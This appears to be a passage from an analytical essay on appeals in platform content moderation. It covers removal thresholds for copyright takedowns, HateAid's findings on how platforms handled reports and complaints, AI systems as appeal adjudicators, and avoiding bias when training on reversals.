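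Speed matters as much as participation. If the parody mocks this week's trailer and the appeal takes two weeks, the appeal might repair only 10% of the loss. The threshold would then be 0.79, even if 80% of uploaders appealed.

Infringing uploaders can appeal too. Suppose that 80% of lawful uploaders and 20% of infringing ones appeal, that the platform restores every appealed video, and that three-quarters of the harm on each side is still to come when it does. A removal then prevents only 85% of the harm from an infringing video, and the threshold for removal is 1.6/2.45, or about 0.65. If infringing uploaders appealed as often as lawful ones, removal would prevent only 40% of the harm, and the threshold would return to 0.80, so the appeal system would give the platform no reason to remove more.

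If lawful uploaders appeal four times as often as pirates, an appeal is evidence that the notice was wrong. It divides the odds that the notice is well founded by four, so a probability of 0.70 (odds of 7 to 3) falls to about 0.37. Appeals would stop being useful evidence if pirates learned that anyone who objected got their video back, so the platform still needs to look at what the uploader sends.

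The reviewer on appeal also should not reuse a threshold that the platform lowered because appeals exist. If the appeal is the uploader's last chance, nobody will correct a mistake. With three-quarters of both harms still to come, the remaining harms are 3 for wrongful removal and 0.75 for wrongful retention, so the threshold is again 0.80. A system could therefore reasonably remove a parody at 0.70 and restore it on appeal, even if the uploader sent nothing new.

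Lowering the threshold shifts harm onto people who don't appeal. At 0.62, the system removes more lawful parodies, and uploaders who don't appeal still lose the full 4. If uploaders who write the platform's main language are more likely to appeal, the extra wrongful removals will do the most harm to those who don't write it. A platform can reduce this effect by offering one-click appeals and telling uploaders about them at the moment of removal. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes YouTube creators who publish videos challenging copyright claims. Public complaints may work, as they did for Shokin, but they favor people with an audience.

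### When the platform refuses the claimant

Claimants need appeals too. Under US copyright law, a refused claimant can correct the notice and send it again, or sue. The DSA treats a refusal as a decision that the claimant can contest. HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, tested how well this works in *Rights without reach* (2025). Lawyers selected 301 items they considered very likely to be illegal, mostly hate speech, threats, insults and defamation. Staff reported the items to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and then pursued 134 internal complaints.

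Platforms removed 44% of the material HateAid considered illegal after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Internal complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. After all the remedies HateAid tried, 57% of the items had been removed. HateAid chose the cases and judged their illegality itself, so these are not typical rates, and a platform might dispute some of the judgments.

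The platforms also rejected complaints faster. In 2024 Facebook took more than seven days to decide half of them, and in 2025 it decided 94% within three days. Instagram also sped up, and no complaint about it succeeded in 2025. If a platform reported only the speed of its appeals, they would seem to have improved.

YouTube sent no decision on almost half of HateAid's reports in 2024 and a third in 2025, and it offered no internal complaint process for comments. An uploader can see that a video has disappeared, but a claimant who gets no answer may not know whether to wait or complain. A platform should treat a report as refused if it hasn't answered within a fixed time, so that the claimant can appeal.

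Delays limited how much the outside bodies helped. HateAid took 50 cases to them, and half had no decision after 90 days. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days, and it disagreed with the platform in 63% of the cases it examined about content left up. The simulation by Truong and colleagues suggests that a person falsely accused in a post may gain little from winning that late.

Delay hurts the two sides differently because a removed video usually stays down while its uploader appeals, and a reported image usually stays up while a refused claimant appeals. If the image is intimate, the platform should hide it as soon as the claimant appeals with a plausible reason, and then have a person decide. To stop an abuser from repeatedly hiding a performer's clip, the platform can require new evidence from the claimant before hiding the same file again. The performer also needs a way to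 object, which the Take It Down Act does not require platforms to provide.

Appeals by claimants raise the threshold, unlike appeals by uploaders, which lower it. If 80% of wrongly refused studios appeal and recover 75% of what they would have lost, *K* falls from 1 to 0.4. If only 5% of parodists appeal, the threshold then rises to 3.85/4.25, or about 0.91. Large claimants with legal departments are likely to appeal far more often than amateur parodists, which is a reason to give parodists more benefit of the doubt at the first decision.

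### Software that hears appeals from software

An AI system can decide an appeal in seconds, which would avoid much of the harm that delay causes. But running the same model again on the same file barely counts as an appeal. Suppose a system has made 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrongful, and every uploader appeals. If the model changes 14% of its verdicts at random, the rate at which models contradicted themselves in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it will restore 14 lawful items and 126 unlawful ones. The platform could report that 14% of appeals succeed, though nine out of ten reversals would be mistakes. Real changes would probably cluster in close cases, so the result would not be this bad, but the platform could not tell from the success rate alone how many reversals were correct.

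A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models trained on similar material may misread the same parody. New facts help more, and an agent can collect them. In Goldman's case, one archived page settled the dispute.

European law already requires a person to be involved in handling complaints, but users can't easily check whether one was. HateAid found that TikTok decided 76% of its complaints in 2024 in exactly 30 minutes. X decided 88% of complaints in under an hour. HateAid suspects that both companies automate these decisions, while X states that people review all reports and complaints. Regular timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that no one looked, because a company could release its answers on a schedule. A better test would be to submit appeals that contain a decisive fact, such as a valid license, and see whether the answers take account of it.

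People could review a much larger share of appeals than of first decisions. At four minutes each, the 12.8 million Content ID disputes of 2025 would take about 500 full-time reviewers, assuming 1,700 working hours a year. Checking all 2.5 billion claims would take nearly 100,000. Ownership disputes would often need more than four minutes, and some would need documents that no reviewer has. Still, a company of YouTube's size could afford to examine a much larger share of disputes than it does now.

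Where the law leaves a choice, software could grant appeals that turn on a simple check, such as a notice that names the wrong file. A person should decide before a platform:

- rejects an appeal against the closure of an account;
- makes an intimate image visible again;
- rejects a claim of parody or another fair use;
- chooses between two parties who both have documents.

In each of these cases, another mistake would be harmful and hard to undo. The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and, as in an audit, should not see the system's score before deciding.

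### What the system should learn from reversals

Platforms will want to train their systems on successful appeals because they provide many examples of mistakes at little cost, but these examples come only from people who complained. Suppose a system wrongly removes 1,000 videos from professional channels and 1,000 from hobbyists. If 40% of the professionals and 4% of the hobbyists appeal, and every appeal succeeds, the platform collects 400 corrections from professionals and 40 from hobbyists. A model trained on these records, with every other removal marked as correct, would learn that removals from hobbyists are almost always right. It would then remove more hobbyists' videos, and few of those uploaders would appeal.

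The platform can weight each correction by one over the group's appeal rate. Each professional's correction then counts as 2.5 cases and each hobbyist's as 25, which recovers 1,000 errors for each group. But the platform can only learn the true appeal rates from a random audit, so it should use the audited sample as its main training data and for calibration. It should use appeals mostly to learn which new kinds of error to look for.

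The reason for a reversal matters too. If a claimant let a dispute expire, the platform knows only that the claimant didn't answer, and it should not record the claim as false. If the uploader produced a license, the match was correct, and the system needs to ask about licenses. If a reviewer found that a video was parody, the system misjudged the material. Training the system on all three as "wrongful removal" would make it discount correct matches.

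A reversal can also help people who never complained. When the agent withdrew her claim against Goldman's file, Scribd had a reason to recheck the dozens of other addresses in the same notice. Within minutes of any reversal, an AI adjudicator could search for other removals that relied on the same claimant, reference file or reasoning. It could restore files clearly removed by mistake, send doubtful cases to a person and tell the uploaders what had happened.
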